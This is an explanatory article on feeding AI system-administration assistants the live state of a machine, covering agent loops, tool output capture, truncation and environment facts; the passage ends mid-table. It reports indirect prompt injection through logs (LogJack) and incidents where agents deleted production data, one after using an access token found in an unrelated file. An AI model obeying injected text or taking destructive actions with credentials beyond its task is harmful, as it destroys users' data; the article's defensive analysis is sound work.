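# Giving AI assistants the live state of a system: the context they need and the risks of feeding them command output

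## How an assistant comes to know anything about a machine

An AI assistant for system administration is a language model, together with the software around it, that answers questions about a computer and suggests commands for a person to run on it. Some of these assistants run in the terminal, the window where a person types commands and reads their output. Others are part of the tools that operations staff use to manage servers. People use them when a service will not start, a disk fills up or a machine takes minutes to boot. A good answer usually depends on the live state of the system, meaning the current state of its software, settings, processes, disk, memory and network. The model has none of this information unless a person or program includes it as text in the model's input.

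Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a server operating system, has an optional assistant that users call by typing `c` and a question. According to Red Hat's *Interacting with the command-line assistant powered by RHEL Lightspeed*, the assistant cannot look at the machine it runs on, so if a user asks how much memory is free, it replies with a command that would show the figure. In a similar example from Red Hat's blog post introducing the tool, a user asked why "this system" was slow to boot, and the assistant explained three `systemd-analyze` commands that break down the boot time. The advice is decent, but it applies equally to any RHEL machine and does not tell the user why this one is slow.

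The same post gives a solution: `free -m | c "how much free memory do I have on this system?"`. The `free -m` command prints the machine's memory figures, and the vertical bar (a pipe) passes that text to the assistant along with the question. The model is the same, but the text it reads now includes the number.

### What the model can see

A language model can draw on its training and its context. In training, the developer adjusts the model on a very large body of text. This ended before the conversation began, so it covers how Linux works in general but nothing that happened on a particular server this morning. The context is all the text the model can see when it writes its next answer.

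For the RHEL assistant, Red Hat's *Frequently asked questions about user data security* lists what goes into that context: standing instructions from the vendor, passages of documentation that a search has turned up, and the user's question. The documentation makes the assistant better informed about RHEL. It adds nothing about the machine, so any fact about the machine has to arrive with the question. Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives a general version of the rule for developers who build on the company's Claude models: whatever lies outside the training data, or is specific to one's own system, needs a tool to fetch it. (A tool, in this sense, is an operation that the software offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a command.)

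Some software automatically gives the assistant a few facts about the machine. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant for the terminal, and counts the text in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. About 7,850 tokens are in the context before the user types a 45-token request. Most are instructions, project conventions and notes from earlier sessions. Only 280 describe the environment: the working directory, the platform, the operating system version, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) and whether the directory is under version control. They do not cover free memory, running processes or recent errors, so even an assistant that loads a lot of text unprompted starts with little information about the computer.

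### One exchange, step by step

Claude Code is an agent, an assistant that can run commands and read the results, so it can fetch the rest itself. OpenAI's equivalent is Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens between a user's question and the answer.

1. The user types a question.
2. The software adds facts and rules of its own. Codex adds the working directory, the user's shell and a description of which files and network connections its commands may touch.
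3. The software sends all of this to the model, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a command.
4. If the reply is a request, the software runs the command.
5. The software appends the command output, meaning the text that the command prints, to the end of what it sent before.
6. The software sends the longer text to the model, which replies again. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until a reply contains no request.

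In this loop, the model only writes requests in a fixed format, and ordinary software executes them. Anthropic describes this division as a contract between the application and the model. The software can therefore always refuse a request, or stop and ask a person, before executing it.

In 2026, Red Hat published a complete example that uses an open-source agent called goose. After alerts that the main filesystem of a RHEL machine is 91% full, an administrator asks goose what is taking up the space. The model makes five requests, and the administrator approves each one.

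| Request | What the output showed |
|---|---|
| Disk usage | Root filesystem 91% full, 23.5 GB used |
| Largest directories in `/` | `/home` 17.1 GB, `/usr` 4.7 GB, `/var` 1.2 GB |
| Largest files in `/home` | No files |
| Largest directories in `/home` | `/home/brian` 17.1 GB |
| Largest directories in `/home/brian` | `virtual-machines` 16.6 GB |

The exchange took just under two minutes. Most of the requests depended on an earlier output. For example, the model could not have started with `/home/brian`, because nothing in its context mentioned that directory until the fourth output. Even the empty third output was useful, since it meant that the space had to be in subdirectories.

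The final answer reasonably recommends moving or deleting unused virtual machine images. But the outputs contain only names and sizes, and nothing in the context shows whether any of the machines is unused, so the administrator has to check before deleting anything.

### The context as a sequence

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context before step $t$ as

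$$C_t = (p, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

with $p$ standing for the prompt, $a_i$ for the $i$-th action that the model requested and $o_i$ for the tool output that came back. (Tool output is anything a tool returns to the model. Command output is the commonest kind in a terminal.) In the disk example, $p$ contains the administrator's question, $a_1$ is the request for disk usage and $o_1$ is the report of 91%.

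Liu and colleagues stress that each output is a snapshot. If the administrator now deletes 10 GB of disk images, the line showing 91% stays in the context unchanged, and the model reads it again on every later turn. The new figure enters the context only if a person or program measures again, and the old figure remains alongside it.

Software could go back and correct the old line, but an edit near the top of the prompt would prevent the provider from reusing most of its earlier computation. Bolin explains that the provider can reuse computation from the previous call only up to the point where the two prompts first differ, so Codex deliberately keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next one. When the user moves to another directory mid-conversation, Codex therefore appends a second description of the environment and leaves the first in place. As a result, the context gradually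 fills with lines that are no longer true.

The outputs also share one stream of text with the instructions. Codex labels the messages in its initial prompt with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry. Bolin lists four, in falling order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. These labels are only hints, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will follow them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a current language model enforces no security boundary between instructions and data, unlike a database, which can keep commands and stored data strictly apart. The model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

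This makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants text that the model will read as data, to steer what the model does. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. The *prompt injection* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, traces the weakness to joining untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. An agent does this each time it appends an output to the context. On a server, the untrusted part could be a log entry that records what a visitor typed, or the name of a file.

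### Three ways to get facts into the context

In the oldest and simplest design, the user supplies the text. A user of the RHEL assistant can type facts into the question, attach a file or pipe in the output of a command. In Claude Code, the user can put an exclamation mark in front of a command, as in Anthropic's example `!git status`, to add both the command and its output to the context. The user sees what goes in but has to know which output matters, and someone who knows that might not need much help.

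In one worked example from Red Hat's guide, a web server cannot listen on port 12345 because of SELinux, a Linux security layer that controls which programs may use which files and ports. The administrator first describes the problem in words. A suggested command gives the port the type `httpd_port_t`, which the system rejects as invalid. The administrator then relabels the server's program file and switches on a permanent network permission, but the server still fails. Finally, the administrator pastes in the denial message that SELinux had recorded, and the next command, which uses the type `http_port_t`, resolves the error. None of the later steps undoes the earlier changes. A single example is little evidence of how often this happens, but here the information that led to the fix came from the machine's own records, and the assistant received it only after the other attempts had failed.

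Software can instead capture output in the background. According to Warp's *Blocks as context*, the Warp terminal automatically includes any command that the user runs inside a conversation with its agent, so the user can run a command and then ask about the result. iTerm2, a terminal for the Mac, can go further. Its *AI Chat* documentation describes a setting that attaches the visible screen to every message. The user doesn't have to remember to paste the error, but the software sends whatever is on the screen, even if it is irrelevant to the question or the user would not have chosen to share it. RHEL's optional capture mode records the session, but the user still has to specify which earlier command's output to include with the question.

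In the third design, the model requests what it needs through tools. In the disk example, goose got its tools from a server program for RHEL that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. One of the questions Red Hat suggests trying after connecting the server is "How much memory is being used on this system?", which is nearly the same question that the `c` assistant cannot answer. According to Red Hat, its package of goose sends requests to the same hosted service as `c`, so the difference comes from what each program can fetch from the machine.

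Tools also have drawbacks. Each request adds at least one more round trip to the model, and the model may look in the wrong place. A person who pipes in the right log provides the needed context in one step.

Products often combine these designs. A chat in iTerm2 cannot see the terminal unless the user links it to a session. A linked chat has separate permissions for checking the terminal's state (the current directory, the last command and whether it succeeded), viewing the session's contents and running commands. The user can set each permission to "never", "ask" or "always".

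### Advice that a person carries out, and commands that an agent runs

Those separate permissions reflect a useful distinction between seeing a machine's state and changing it. All five of goose's requests in the disk example only read information. The RHEL server that handled them is read-only by default, and an administrator has to enable changes explicitly.

When an assistant only suggests commands, a person has to run them. In a short example from Red Hat's guide, a remote-login service fails to start, and the assistant suggests a command that displays the service's log. The administrator runs it and learns that someone has typed `Porrt` for `Port` in a settings file, then asks for a command to correct the spelling and runs that too. At each step, someone who can see the machine has a chance to notice that a suggestion does not fit. This safeguard is imperfect, since the administrator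 in the SELinux example ran several commands that did not help, one of which changed a setting permanently. Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2026) tells users to review the assistant's output each time before using it. This is sensible, but a user who could judge every command would have less reason to ask for one.

An agent that can run commands can act on a wrong inference from one output within seconds. How much a person still checks depends on the settings. Red Hat's package of goose asks for approval before it calls a tool. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before each file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also describes an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. Recent versions start terminal sessions in the automatic mode, so anyone setting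 up an agent should check which mode it starts in.

### Four ways the feed can fail

A fact can be missing, as in the slow-boot example, and the model then either guesses or gives advice that would suit any machine. A fact can also be out of date because the machine has changed since the command ran. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that models can answer with an old value even when the current one is also in the context. The model can misread a fact, for instance by taking megabytes for gigabytes. The text can also contain an attack. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models acting as debugging agents, most of which could be led to download and run an attacker's code.

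## Choosing which facts about the system to supply

If the context doesn't include the operating system, the model can only guess which form of some commands to suggest. Red Hat's guide corrects the misspelt `Porrt` in the remote-login settings with `sudo sed -i s/Porrt/Port/g /etc/ssh/sshd_config`. This works on RHEL, which has the GNU version of the text-editing program `sed`, but fails on macOS, which has the BSD version. BSD `sed` requires a suffix for a backup copy after `-i`, so it treats the correction as the suffix and the file's name as the editing instruction. A Mac needs `sed -i ''`, which fails on RHEL.

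A dozen facts of this kind are enough for most everyday advice. The table lists them roughly in order of how much advice depends on each, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Fact | Command | Right here | Wrong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | `sed -i s/a/b/ file` | Linux | macOS: error |
| Its version | `pip install requests` | Debian 11 | Debian 12: refuses to install outside a virtual environment |
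| Shell | `echo ${files[1]}` | bash: prints the second item | zsh: prints the first item |
| Processor type | Any program built for x86_64 | Intel or AMD server | ARM server: will not start |
| Package manager | `sudo dnf install httpd` | RHEL | Debian: needs `apt` and the package name `apache2` |
| User privileges | `journalctl -u httpd` | Administrator: full log | Ordinary account: may show no entries |
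| Working directory | `rm -r build` | Folder of generated files | Folder of source files with the same name |
| Container or host | `systemctl restart httpd` | Host | Most containers: no service manager to restart it |
| Local or remote | `sudo ip link set eth0 down` | At the machine's own keyboard | Over a remote login: cuts the connection |
| Production or test | `kubectl delete -k apps/` | Test cluster | Production cluster: removes what customers use |
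| Date and time zone | `journalctl --since 09:00` | Server on the user's time | Server on another time zone: wrong hours |
| Recent changes | `sudo dnf history undo last` | After a faulty update | After a bad settings edit: reverses an unrelated update |

In the upper half of the table, a wrong guess usually produces an error, and the user loses a minute. The zsh example is an exception because it prints a plausible but wrong item. In the lower half, the command often succeeds on the wrong target. The production label matters for only a small share of questions, but a mistake there does far more harm than a failed `sed`.

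Red Hat sensibly recommends creating a separate account without administrator rights for its MCP server. However, a log might then look empty because the account cannot read its entries, and a model without information about the account's privileges could conclude that nothing went wrong.

The facts should also come from the machine itself, not the title of a manual. Red Hat's remote-login example checks a service called `ssh`, the Debian name, and later restarts it as `sshd`, the RHEL name. Another example, in the RHEL 10 guide, shows the package `httpd-2.4.62-2.fc40`, a build for Fedora 40. Neither slip matters much to a human reader, but a model could copy the wrong name into a command.

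### A web server that could not use its port

That Fedora package appears in the SELinux session, where the web server `httpd` could not listen on port 12345. SELinux labels each file, process and port with a type, and its policy defines which types of process may use which types of port.

The administrator restarts the server, which fails with a general error, and asks "why did httpd fail to start" without mentioning the port. The settings printed at the start list only port 80, so someone must have changed the port, but the guide never shows the change. The next question mentions SELinux and a port but doesn't give the port number. After a search for a file that does not exist, the administrator finally writes that SELinux won't let `httpd` listen on port 12345. The assistant replies with the invalid type `httpd_port_t`.

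The administrator supplies the denial message only after two more rounds of changes. It shows that a process of type `httpd_t` tried to bind to port 12345, which had type `unreserved_port_t`. The type that finally works, `http_port_t`, is one letter shorter than the first attempt.

| Command on the way | What it does | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| `chcon -R -t httpd_var_run_t` | Nothing as printed, because it names no file | No |
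| `semanage port -a -t httpd_port_t -p tcp 12345` | Nothing, because the type does not exist | No |
| `chcon -t httpd_exec_t /usr/sbin/httpd` | Gives the server program the label it normally has anyway | Very probably not |
| `setenforce 1` | Turns on enforcement, presumably on already, since SELinux blocks nothing without it | No |
| `setsebool -P httpd_can_network_connect=1` | Permanently allows the web server to open connections to other machines | No |
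| `semanage port -a -t http_port_t -p tcp 12345` | Gives the port a type that web servers may listen on | Yes |

The worrying command is `setsebool`. Listening on a port doesn't require it, and at the end of the session the server still has a permission that an intruder could use.

This is an example from a manual, not an experiment, so it doesn't show that the denial message produced the right answer. The earlier question already named the program, the port and SELinux, and asking it a second time might have worked too. The denial adds the exact operation and the port's current type. It does not contain `http_port_t`, so the model still had to get that name from its training or from Red Hat's documentation. The user could have supplied more direct information from the start by running `semanage port -l`, which lists the port types on the machine. `httpd_port_t` would not have been among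 them.

### The right command on the wrong machine

In the SELinux session, everyone agreed on which machine had the problem. But administrators often work on several machines at once, and the commands look the same on all of them.

When a user logs in to a remote server, an assistant installed on their laptop still reads the laptop's operating system and directory. Its context may then describe a Mac while the user types on Linux. Red Hat's MCP server can connect to several machines in one conversation, so a memory figure without a machine name could belong to any of them. Red Hat's sample settings also include `StrictHostKeyChecking no`, which stops the remote-login program from asking for confirmation when it connects to an unfamiliar machine. This is convenient for an agent, but it removes one check that an address leads to the intended server.

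Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of servers, called a cluster, and `kubectl` is its command-line tool. Unless the user names a cluster, `kubectl` uses the "current context" in a settings file, which may be left over from earlier work. (This is unrelated to the model's context.) *My Script Deleted Staging* (2026) describes how an engineer ran a script to clear a test cluster while the current context still pointed to staging, the rehearsal copy of production. The script contained three `kubectl delete` commands and was the only one in the project that did not set the cluster itself, so it deleted resources from staging. Flux, a tool that restores a cluster from a stored description, rebuilt them in ten minutes. No AI was involved, but an agent running the same script would use the same default.

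Terraform creates and removes cloud resources based on a written description. It records what it has created in a state file, stored by default in the working directory, and `terraform destroy` deletes whatever that file lists. Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, this way in February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) gives a detailed timeline, and Rootly's later interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds to it.

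Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform project as the course platform, although the agent had advised keeping them separate. He had just moved to a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. According to the interview, the plan listed about a hundred resources where Grigorev expected five or six, and the agent was already creating them because he had switched off its permission checks. He stopped the agent before it finished.

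Grigorev then asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and told it not to touch production. While it worked, he copied an archive with the old state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working directory, which replaced the nearly empty state file with the one for production, and Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, he thought it sounded reasonable and let the command run.

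The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. It also deleted the automatic backups Grigorev had counted on. Amazon's support staff found a copy he could not see and restored it about 24 hours later. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

Before the archive arrived, the same command would have removed only duplicates, and nothing in the command's text shows the difference. `terraform state list`, which prints every resource in the current state file, would have shown the production database. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so some of the relevant information was already in its context, but neither it nor Grigorev connected the new file with the command.

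Better facts would not have removed every cause of the database's destruction. Grigorev had merged two projects and let the agent run without approval, and he blames himself, not the agent. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports the same sequence of events in Fortune, relying largely on Grigorev's account. Grigorev's main fix was to supply the missing fact by moving the state file to shared storage, so that every computer now reads the same one. He also decided to review each Terraform plan and run the commands himself.

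A second incident shows that even an accurate label can fail to prevent a mistake. In April 2026, an agent in the Cursor code editor deleted the production data of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the firm's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it had a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also reported this explanation. Such an explanation is weak evidence, because a model writes it afterwards and can produce a plausible story about almost any mistake.

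Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. The agent was working in staging, but its token also gave it access to production. Railway later recovered the data, but the incident shows that an assistant needs to know what its credentials can change as well as where it is working.

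### What current tools send

Few tools supply that information. *Shai*, a shell assistant whose code is public, supplies the fewest facts. Version 0.3.1 always identifies the operating system and shell, and can also send the current folder, a directory listing, environment variables and installed programs. The listing requires a program called `tree`. If `tree` is missing, shai omits the listing without a warning.

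OpenAI's Codex began with a different set of facts. The code change *Add environment_context* introduced a block with the working directory, version-control information, and the rules for approvals and file access. By February 2026 the block also included the date and time zone. A sample in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex code, contains both, along with the shell.

Research agents often get more of these facts. The baseline agent in *CoTrace* (2026), a study of how to train agents for terminal work, receives the working directory, a 20-line file listing, and the available interpreters and package managers. *Terminal-World* (2026) includes a fuller description in its instructions for an agent that prepares practice machines. In a few lines, it gives the operating system (Debian 13), kernel version, processor type, an ordinary user who can use `sudo`, the working directory, and the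 versions of the main tools.

| Tool | Facts in its standard block | Not in the block |
|---|---|---|
| shai | Operating system, shell | Processor type, privileges, date |
| Claude Code | Working directory, platform, operating system version, shell, version control | Privileges, container or host |
| Codex | Working directory, shell, access rules, date, time zone | Processor type, container or host |
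| CoTrace's baseline | Working directory, files, interpreters, package managers | Privileges, date |
| Terminal-World's example | System, kernel, processor, user, directory, tools | Date, recent changes |

None of these blocks marks a machine as production or test, and none lists what the available credentials can reach. People decide which machines are production, so someone usually has to write that down, unlike a processor type, which software can detect.

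Atuin, a tool for recording and searching shell history, now has an AI assistant that lets users supply facts in files called `TERMINAL.md`. The assistant looks for these files in the current directory, every directory above it and the user's settings folder, and sends up to ten of them to the model, each limited to 10,000 characters. A team could write "this directory manages production" in one of them.

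The file can also contain commands. Atuin's example is the line ``My username: !`whoami` ``. When the assistant reads the file, it runs `whoami` and sends the output in place of the command. A line with `kubectl config current-context` would supply the name of the current cluster. But Atuin keeps the loaded file for the rest of the session, so if the user switches clusters, the old name remains until they type `/reload`.

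Many people download projects that strangers wrote, so it matters whether the assistant asks for consent before running commands from a project's file. Atuin's permissions documentation says the assistant asks before using any tool on the user's machine, including the one that runs shell commands, but its list of tools doesn't include commands embedded in `TERMINAL.md`. The page about that file says these commands run when the assistant reads it, and doesn't mention asking the user first. The assistant may ask anyway, but it is safer to assume that opening it inside a downloaded project can run that project's commands.

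A project can include its own permission file, and a permission file deeper in the directory tree overrides those above it. A downloaded project could therefore allow shell commands that the user's own settings forbid.

IBM's terminal agent, Bob Shell, is more careful. It asks whether the user trusts a folder, and until then it uses only tools that need no approval, such as reading files. In non-interactive mode, however, it trusts any folder the user has not made a decision about, so anyone who runs it from a script has to set those decisions first.

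### Whether more facts help

These facts seem to improve advice, and for `sed` they clearly do. Their overall benefit is harder to establish because most experiments change several things at once.

*Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automated search to improve the software around a model, including an agent for a benchmark of terminal tasks. The main change it found for that agent was to add a snapshot of the machine to the first prompt: the working directory, up to 20 files, programming languages, package managers and available memory. According to the search log, this was predicted to save three to five turns on tasks with many software dependencies. The saving wasn't measured, but the reasoning is sound, since an agent without the snapshot has to use turns to find the same facts. The snapshot command has a 15-second limit, so a slow machine can't delay the agent longer than that. If the command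 fails, the agent starts without the snapshot and without an error.

In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), Huawei's openJiuwen team tested a more elaborate version with an agent that operates desktop programs. Before the agent acts, the software takes a snapshot of the operating system, application versions, open windows, files and date. A read-only pass then checks whether the files and programs named in the task exist. The full system completed 93.5% of tasks on the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, 10.1 percentage points more than Anthropic's own agent with the same model. Results got worse or more expensive when the team removed the snapshot together with the other checks, so the snapshot's own contribution is unknown.

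More information can also make a model perform worse. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) studied agents that write database queries. It compared two substitutes for a tool, one that revealed the same information as the tool and one that revealed more about the database. The extra information improved the performance of a model with 9 billion parameters by 6.2 percentage points but reduced that of stronger models by 1.2 to 7.4 points. The result may not carry over from databases to shells, but it is a reason to test a longer block with the model that will read it.

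The platform may matter too. *RepoLaunch* (2026) tested an agent that builds other people's software, with and without instructions and prepared environments specific to each programming language. These aids helped more on Windows than on Linux, which the paper attributes to Windows' more complicated commands and extra dependencies. They go well beyond a list of facts, but the result is consistent with a model needing more help on systems that differ from the usual Linux server.

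The most impressive figures come from *Causely* (2026), in which Dalal, Sara and colleagues test their employer's product. The company, also called Causely, makes software that keeps a live map of a system's services and works out the probable cause of current problems. They tested four agent set-ups on a demonstration shop made of 24 small services. Each set-up answered six questions while the payment service had a defect and three while everything was healthy. It answered every question once with Causely and once without, for 72 runs in total.

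With Causely, correct answers to questions about the root cause rose from 75% to 100%, or from 9 of 12 runs to all 12, judging by the number of questions. The paper's abstract reports this rise for the runs with a fault, but the figures in the results table also include the healthy runs. Across all questions, correct answers rose from 29 to 35 out of 36, and half of that gain came from fewer false alarms on the healthy system. In the runs with a fault, the average time to a diagnosis fell by 63%.

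Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of fault on a small local cluster and did no significance tests. A more basic problem with using the study to judge environment facts is that one of Causely's tools, `get_root_causes`, returns the probable answer to any agent that calls it. The comparison therefore measures the value of a ready-made diagnosis, and a plain list of services and their connections might have helped much less.

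The failures without Causely are more useful for choosing which facts to supply. One agent tried to test a connection, but `kubectl` was not available in its temporary directory. It took the failed test as proof that the checkout service was down and diagnosed an outage on that basis. Another traced errors to a restart 74 minutes earlier, although nothing was wrong. The agents with free access to a shell averaged 1.5 to 3.5 failed calls per run because of mistyped commands, missing programs and wrong paths. A list of the installed tools would probably have prevented some of these failed calls.

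### A minimal checklist

Host names and account names can be sensitive. Red Hat's guide suggests that users describe their environment but lists "system data information" among the things not to enter, so an organisation should decide in advance which data may leave the machine. Users should run the commands below in the session where the suggested command will run, which for a remote server means after logging in.

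For any question:

- Operating system and version: `cat /etc/os-release` on Linux, `sw_vers` on a Mac
- Processor type: `uname -m`
- Shell in use: `ps -p $$` in bash or zsh
- Account and groups: `id`
- Machine and working directory: `hostname` and `pwd`
- Container or host, on Linux with systemd: `systemd-detect-virt --container`
- Date, time and time zone: `date`
- The exact error message, and anything that changed shortly before the problem began

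Before any command that deletes, overwrites or restarts something:

- Production or test, in words that a person wrote
- The current target: `kubectl config current-context` for a cluster, `aws sts get-caller-identity` for an Amazon account, `terraform state list` for a Terraform project
- Everything that the credentials in use can change, including systems outside the task

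## Capturing output, cutting it to size and removing secrets

That checklist describes a machine, but most questions are about why a command has just failed. Linux does not normally save what a command prints, so unless a program was recording it, the text exists only in the terminal window.

### What each method captures

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shell history | Commands | All output, and usually exit codes |
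| Scrollback (the text a terminal keeps) | Recent lines, whatever printed them | Older lines, exit codes, where one command ends and the next begins |
| Recorded session | Everything displayed since recording began | Anything earlier |
| Shell integration | Each command with its own output and exit code | Sessions where the shell doesn't send the markers, such as many remote logins |
| Direct tool call | Output, errors and exit code of what the agent runs | What the user ran, and settings that exist only in the user's shell |

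whai, a small open-source assistant, can read output if the user works in tmux (a program that manages several terminal sessions and keeps their text) or starts a recorded session with `whai shell`. Anywhere else it has only the shell history, and it sends up to 50 recent commands without their output. Sometimes this is enough. In one of whai's own examples, `uv pip install requirements.txt` fails because the user left out `-r`, which a model could work out from the command alone. In another, `git push origin main` fails because a colleague had pushed first, and nothing in the command hints at that.

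Termy, a terminal with a built-in assistant, attaches the last 50 lines of the terminal to each question. That covers a short error but not a long report. *Squeez* (Kovács, 2026), a study of how to shorten tool output, gives the example of a 250-line `kubectl` report on a container that had run out of memory. The reason and the exit code are on lines 26 and 27, so the last 50 lines, which begin at line 201, would omit both.

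On RHEL, the user starts a recording with `c shell --enable-capture`. `c -w 1 "what is this"` then sends the question with the output of the last command, and `-w 2` uses the command before it. The recording must be on before anything goes wrong, and Red Hat warns that the request fails if there are no captured commands. In Red Hat's own remote-login example, the administrator restarts the broken service, turns on the capture, and immediately asks about the last command. By Red Hat's description, that request should fail, because the error appeared before the recording began.

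With shell integration, the shell prints invisible control sequences that mark where the prompt starts, where the output starts and where the command ends. The end marker includes the exit code. A terminal that supports these sequences can separate commands and pass on the output of just one instead of a screenful of text.

Two of the eight permissions that iTerm2 has for a linked chat control most of what the chat can read from a terminal. "Check Terminal State" reveals the directory, the last command's result, the shell, the remote host and the user name. "View Contents" covers the command history, earlier output, the visible screen and any half-typed command line. A sensible setting is "always" for the state, which is short and rarely secret, and "ask" for the contents. If a permission is set to "never", the software doesn't offer the model the functions it covers. "Orchestration" chats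 can read any session by default, although they must ask before typing into one.

An agent gets the cleanest record because its software starts the process and receives everything the process returns. But that process may not match the user's shell. For example, whai runs approved commands in a separate process that lacks any variables the user set but didn't export, so the same command can behave differently for the agent and the user. Rerunning a failed command also repeats its effects, which is harmless for a disk report but not for a half-finished database update.

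### What should travel with the output

Suppose an assistant receives empty output from `grep ERROR app.log`. An exit code of 1 means `grep` read the file and found no match. An exit code of 2 means `grep` could not read the file, and the explanation went to the error stream, a separate channel for error messages. If the assistant receives neither the exit code nor the error stream, it can't tell whether the log had no matching lines or couldn't be read.

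The command matters because the same text can mean different things depending on what produced it. `ps` lists only the processes in the user's own terminal, while `ps aux` lists every process on the machine. The command's start time shows whether the output is older than the last attempted fix, and the host name shows which machine the output came from.

A plain pipe loses most of this. RHEL Lightspeed's *Command Line Assistant*, the manual page for `c`, recommends `my-command | c` for a program that is producing errors. But a pipe carries only standard output, so messages on the error stream go to the user's screen and never reach the assistant. Adding `2>&1` sends both. This version includes the other facts too:

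```
{ date -Is; hostname; echo '$ my-command'
  my-command 2>&1; echo "exit code: $?"; } | c "why does this fail?"
```

Many programs buffer standard output when it goes to a pipe but write errors immediately, so an error can appear above the output from the step that led to it.

The manual page also lists rules for combining inputs, one of which is easy to overlook. If a user pipes in an error, attaches a settings file and adds a question, `c` ignores the piped text, so the answer is based only on the question and the file.

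### How a cut can lose the first error

Red Hat's guide includes an error message for a question and attachment totaling 478.46 KB, against a limit of 2 KB. The assistant trims the text to fit, so the model receives 0.4% of it. RHEL 10.1 raised the limit to 32 KB, which would let through 6.7%. At 100 bytes a line, the model would receive about 20 of nearly 4,800 lines under the old limit and 320 under the new one. The message includes the warning "you may lose some context" but doesn't identify which part is lost.

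The choice of which part of the output to keep matters a lot, because one early fault often causes hundreds of later ones. In an invented example, a program called `shop-api` prints 900 lines and stops. Line 212, the only one that mentions the cause, warns that the program cannot read its database settings, `/etc/shop/db.conf`, because of the file's permissions, and will use defaults. The default address is wrong, so the next 686 lines report refused connections, and then the program gives up.

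With room for 20 lines, the usual methods give these results:

| What the software keeps | What the model reads | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 lines | Start-up messages | Nothing is wrong yet |
| Last 20 lines | Refused connections | The database is down |
| First 10 and last 10 | Start-up messages, refused connections | The database is down |
| First 20 lines containing `ERROR` | Refused connections | The database is down |
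| A model's summary | "Could not reach the database after 686 attempts" | The database is down |

The pattern misses line 212 because the program labelled it `WARN`. Searching for warnings as well would catch it here, but another program might label the same event `INFO`. The summary is accurate but doesn't mention the settings file. A better summary would, but users can't tell whether the one they got left something out. The 32 KB limit keeps line 212 only if the software keeps the beginning of the output, since the last 320 lines start at line 581.

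Collapsing repeats first works better for logs like this one. A short script can treat lines as equal if they differ only in their numbers, then keep the first of each kind with a count. This turns the 686 refused connections into one line. It would not help with a log whose lines are all different.

Another option is to save the full output to a file. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) does this with long outputs and gives the model a 500-character preview, the number of lines and the path. The model can then search the file. Earlier versions kept everything in the conversation, where a single test run could take up 30,000 tokens. An assistant that only suggests commands can't open the file, so the user has to search it.

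Whatever the method, the software should leave a visible mark where it removed text. Otherwise the model may see no error in the output and conclude that none occurred. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined 600 published runs of coding agents and found such marks in only 0.92% of 56,164 outputs, but in 367 of the runs. Most of the marks came with advice, such as to narrow the search with `grep -n`. The agent's next action was a narrower request 76.9% of the time after a mark with advice, compared with 44.0% after a bare mark. The two kinds of mark were not assigned at random, and only 50 were bare, so the advice may not explain the whole gap. Still, advice is worth including because it adds only a few words.

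### Experiments on long and shortened output

Models seem to do worse when tool output is long. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of 108 tasks in real applications, about 15% to 35% of runs contained overlong tool output, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. Tasks that produce long output may be harder, but the paper notes that many were logically simple, such as comparing prices. The models tested are now over a year old.

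But simple ways of shortening output perform badly. Kovács tested several on 618 examples, each a tool output paired with a question about it. The simple methods kept about 10% of the lines, and the two models below kept about 8% of the text.

| Method | Share of the needed lines it kept |
|---|---|
| Last lines | 5% |
| Random lines | 10% |
| First lines | 14% |
| Keyword ranking | 22% |
| General model, 35 billion parameters | 75% |
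| Model trained for this task, 2 billion parameters | 86% |

Surprisingly, the last lines did worse than random ones, but this probably doesn't hold for every kind of output. The answer is often near the end of a build log, but about a third of the full dataset consists of files that an agent opened, where there is no particular reason to expect it there. The experiment also measured only which lines were kept, not whether an agent then solved its task. When asked about one failure in a 176-line service log, the general model mistakenly picked out a later one, a failed payment request.

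Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured task success in *A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression*. They ran one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on the terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied how they processed the output.

| Treatment | Tasks completed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 23.9% ± 2.9 | – |
| Summaries by a model | 20.3% ± 3.2 | 21.3% |
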